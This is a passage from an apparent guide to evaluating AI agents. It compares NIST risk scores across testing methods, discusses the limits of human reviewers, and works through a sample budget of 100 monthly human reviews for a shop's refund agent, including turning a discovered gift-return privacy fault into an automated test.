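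NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse:

| Chatbot | Fixed questions | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The three chatbots had different jobs, so only the figures within a row are comparable. The fixed questions revealed the least risk for the first two chatbots but the most for the meal planner, perhaps because the list included hard cases from the start, such as hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease. Live testers ask more varied questions, but they may never mention an allergy.

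Users and annotators also rated the risk of the same chatbots differently. In field tests of the TV chatbot, users' answers gave a risk score of 5.00, while annotators' labels gave 3.58. For the other two chatbots, users saw less risk than annotators did. NIST averages the two groups' scores for each kind of test, which hides this disagreement, so a team using the method should report them separately. The numbers are only examples. For two of the chatbots, the field testers' scores fall exactly on the steps of the questionnaire's scale, as they would if only one person had answered.

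### Why people are an imperfect standard

All these comparisons treat human judgement as the better measure, but it has serious faults too. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. They still rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average. They disagreed about the last few details, and when the verdict has to be yes or no, even a small disagreement can end in rejection.

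Some questions are also hard for people to answer. In ARIA, annotators who reached the question of whether a chatbot had broken its rules could not decide in 111 of 741 cases. They judged 29% of the rest to be violations. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, every verdict was yes or no, and only 18% were violations. The two sets may contain different conversations, but a team should expect its failure rate to change when it gives reviewers clearer instructions.

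Experts' preferences also affect their ratings. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. Automated graders agreed only weakly with them. This is partly a failure of the graders, but a grader that agreed perfectly with the scientists would also have favoured familiar ideas.

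Human review is also expensive and slow. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. If a full review of a refund conversation takes six minutes, reading the 8,000 runs of the shop's release test would take 800 hours and delay the release by months. Reviewers get tired too, and one who reads the order record carefully at first may only skim it by the fortieth conversation.

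Reviewers have the most trouble judging work they couldn't do themselves. Ho asked Claude Code to rebuild the website for a complex economic model, and the result looked impressive until he compared its predictions with those of the original. Without the original, he might have believed them. Similarly, if a customer returns three of seven items, bought with a 15% discount and part of a gift card, a refund of £61.20 will look plausible to almost any reviewer. Code can calculate the refund and check the amount. Reviewers should see that result and spend their time judging whether the explanation makes sense.

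### Which faults need a person

A person discovering a fault doesn't mean that only a person could have. Many of the faults in these studies would have been easy to catch with a better test:

| Fault that people found | What an automated test could do |
|---|---|
| Code that breaks another part of the project | Catch it, with tests of that part |
| Formatting errors | Catch nearly all of them |
| Missing documentation | Notice that it is missing, but hardly judge whether it helps |
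| Bathroom picture that doesn't match the 3D model | Make a fresh picture from the model and compare |
| Experiment with 22% of answers cut off | Count the empty answers and raise an alarm |
| Cluttered chart | Count the labels, which is a poor proxy |
| Code that works but is hard to maintain | Flag long or repetitive code |
| Meal plan that nobody wants to cook | Very little until people have said what they want |

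Someone can write down a standard in advance for the faults near the top. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found the same weakness, tests that don't fully check what they are supposed to. The remedy is to write more tests, and hiring reviewers to look for broken code every month would waste their time.

Some standards depend on what people want. Code is hard to maintain if the people who later have to change it struggle to do so, and a chart is cluttered if its readers can't find the point. A model can learn to predict such judgements once enough people have made them. Evans trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it beat leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. The ratings still had to come from scientists, and someone would have to collect new ones if opinions changed.

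Which tasks need human judges also changes as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step, which they could do because they had first graded enough charts by hand to trust the result.

### Spending 100 reviews a month

Suppose the refund agent now handles 3,000 conversations a month. The automated graders score all of them. Staff have ten hours, enough for 100 full reviews, and divide them like this:

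| Use | Reviews | How the shop chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 50 | At random from all 3,000 |
| Severe or disputed cases | 25 | From a list of warning signs |
| Exploration | 15 | The reviewer decides |
| Checks on the reviewers | 10 | Conversations that experienced staff handled |

The random sample is for estimating how often the agent and the graders are wrong, so reviewers read it without seeing the automated verdicts. If the graders passed 46 of the 50 conversations, and reviewers reject five of those passes and accept one of the four failures, the reviewers' pass rate is 84% (42 of 50), compared with the graders' 92%. With one month of data, the 95% interval for the reviewers' rate runs from about 71% to 92%. Three months with the same results would narrow it to between 77% and 89%, provided nobody changes the agent in the meantime.

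A sample of 50 conversations will often miss rare faults. A fault that affects 1 in 100 conversations has about a 40% chance of appearing in the sample, and one that affects 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance. The shop therefore sets aside 25 reviews for severe or disputed cases, where faults are more likely. Severe cases include an order that the agent opened after a failed identity check, or a refund above £200. A case is disputed if the customer complains, or if the model grader changes its verdict when it grades the same reply again.

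In one month this might produce seven severe cases and 54 disputed ones. Staff read all seven and choose 18 of the 54 at random. If six of the 18 are bad, about 18 of the 54 probably are. As in the transcript review, these results must be left out of the overall estimate. If four of the severe cases were also bad and the shop pooled all 75 reviews, the agent's acceptance rate would appear to be 76% instead of 84%, only because staff had deliberately reviewed cases that were more likely to be bad.

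When exploring, the reviewer works without the rubric. They might play a customer with a problem of their own, or follow one real customer through three conversations about the same order. The equivalent of ARIA's question about cooking the meal is whether the reviewer would buy from the shop again after the conversation.

Suppose a reviewer tries to return a birthday present using a gift receipt. The agent checks the receipt, pays the right amount in store credit and explains everything politely. Then it emails a confirmation to the person who bought the present. Every automated grader passes the conversation because nobody had written a rule about this, but a human judge will see that the email tells the giver about a return the recipient may have wanted to keep private.

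The shop should now turn the discovery into a test, so that no reviewer has to make it again:

1. A manager decides what should happen. Here, the agent must not contact the buyer when someone else returns a gift.
2. An engineer writes a check for messages to the buyer and runs it on the month's stored conversations. It finds 40 gift returns, and in 31 of them the agent sent the email.
3. Staff try the check on known good and bad results, including a buyer who returns the gift themselves and should get the email.
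4. The engineer adds several gift returns to the test items, and the check runs on every conversation from then on.

The last ten reviews use METR's idea of grading human work alongside the agent's. Staff take conversations that experienced colleagues handled, remove names and signatures, and mix these conversations in with the others. If reviewers accept 54 of 60 over six months, or 90%, the agent's 84% looks much closer to what the shop already gets from people. The uncertainty range for that 90% is about 80% to 95%, so the six-point difference is weak evidence that people do better. Reading the six rejected conversations may be more useful, because a reviewer who fails a colleague for apologising only once probably needs a clearer rubric. Shuffling the order of all the reviews also lets the shop check whether verdicts get harsher or more careless towards the end of a session.

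The split should change with what the reviews find. If most disputed cases come from one unclear rule, fixing the rule frees those reviews for exploration. If the random sample keeps turning up faults that an existing check should have caught, the engineers need to repair the check before anyone looks for new faults.

Some discoveries will have to stay with the reviewers until managers agree on a rule, as in the hospital case.
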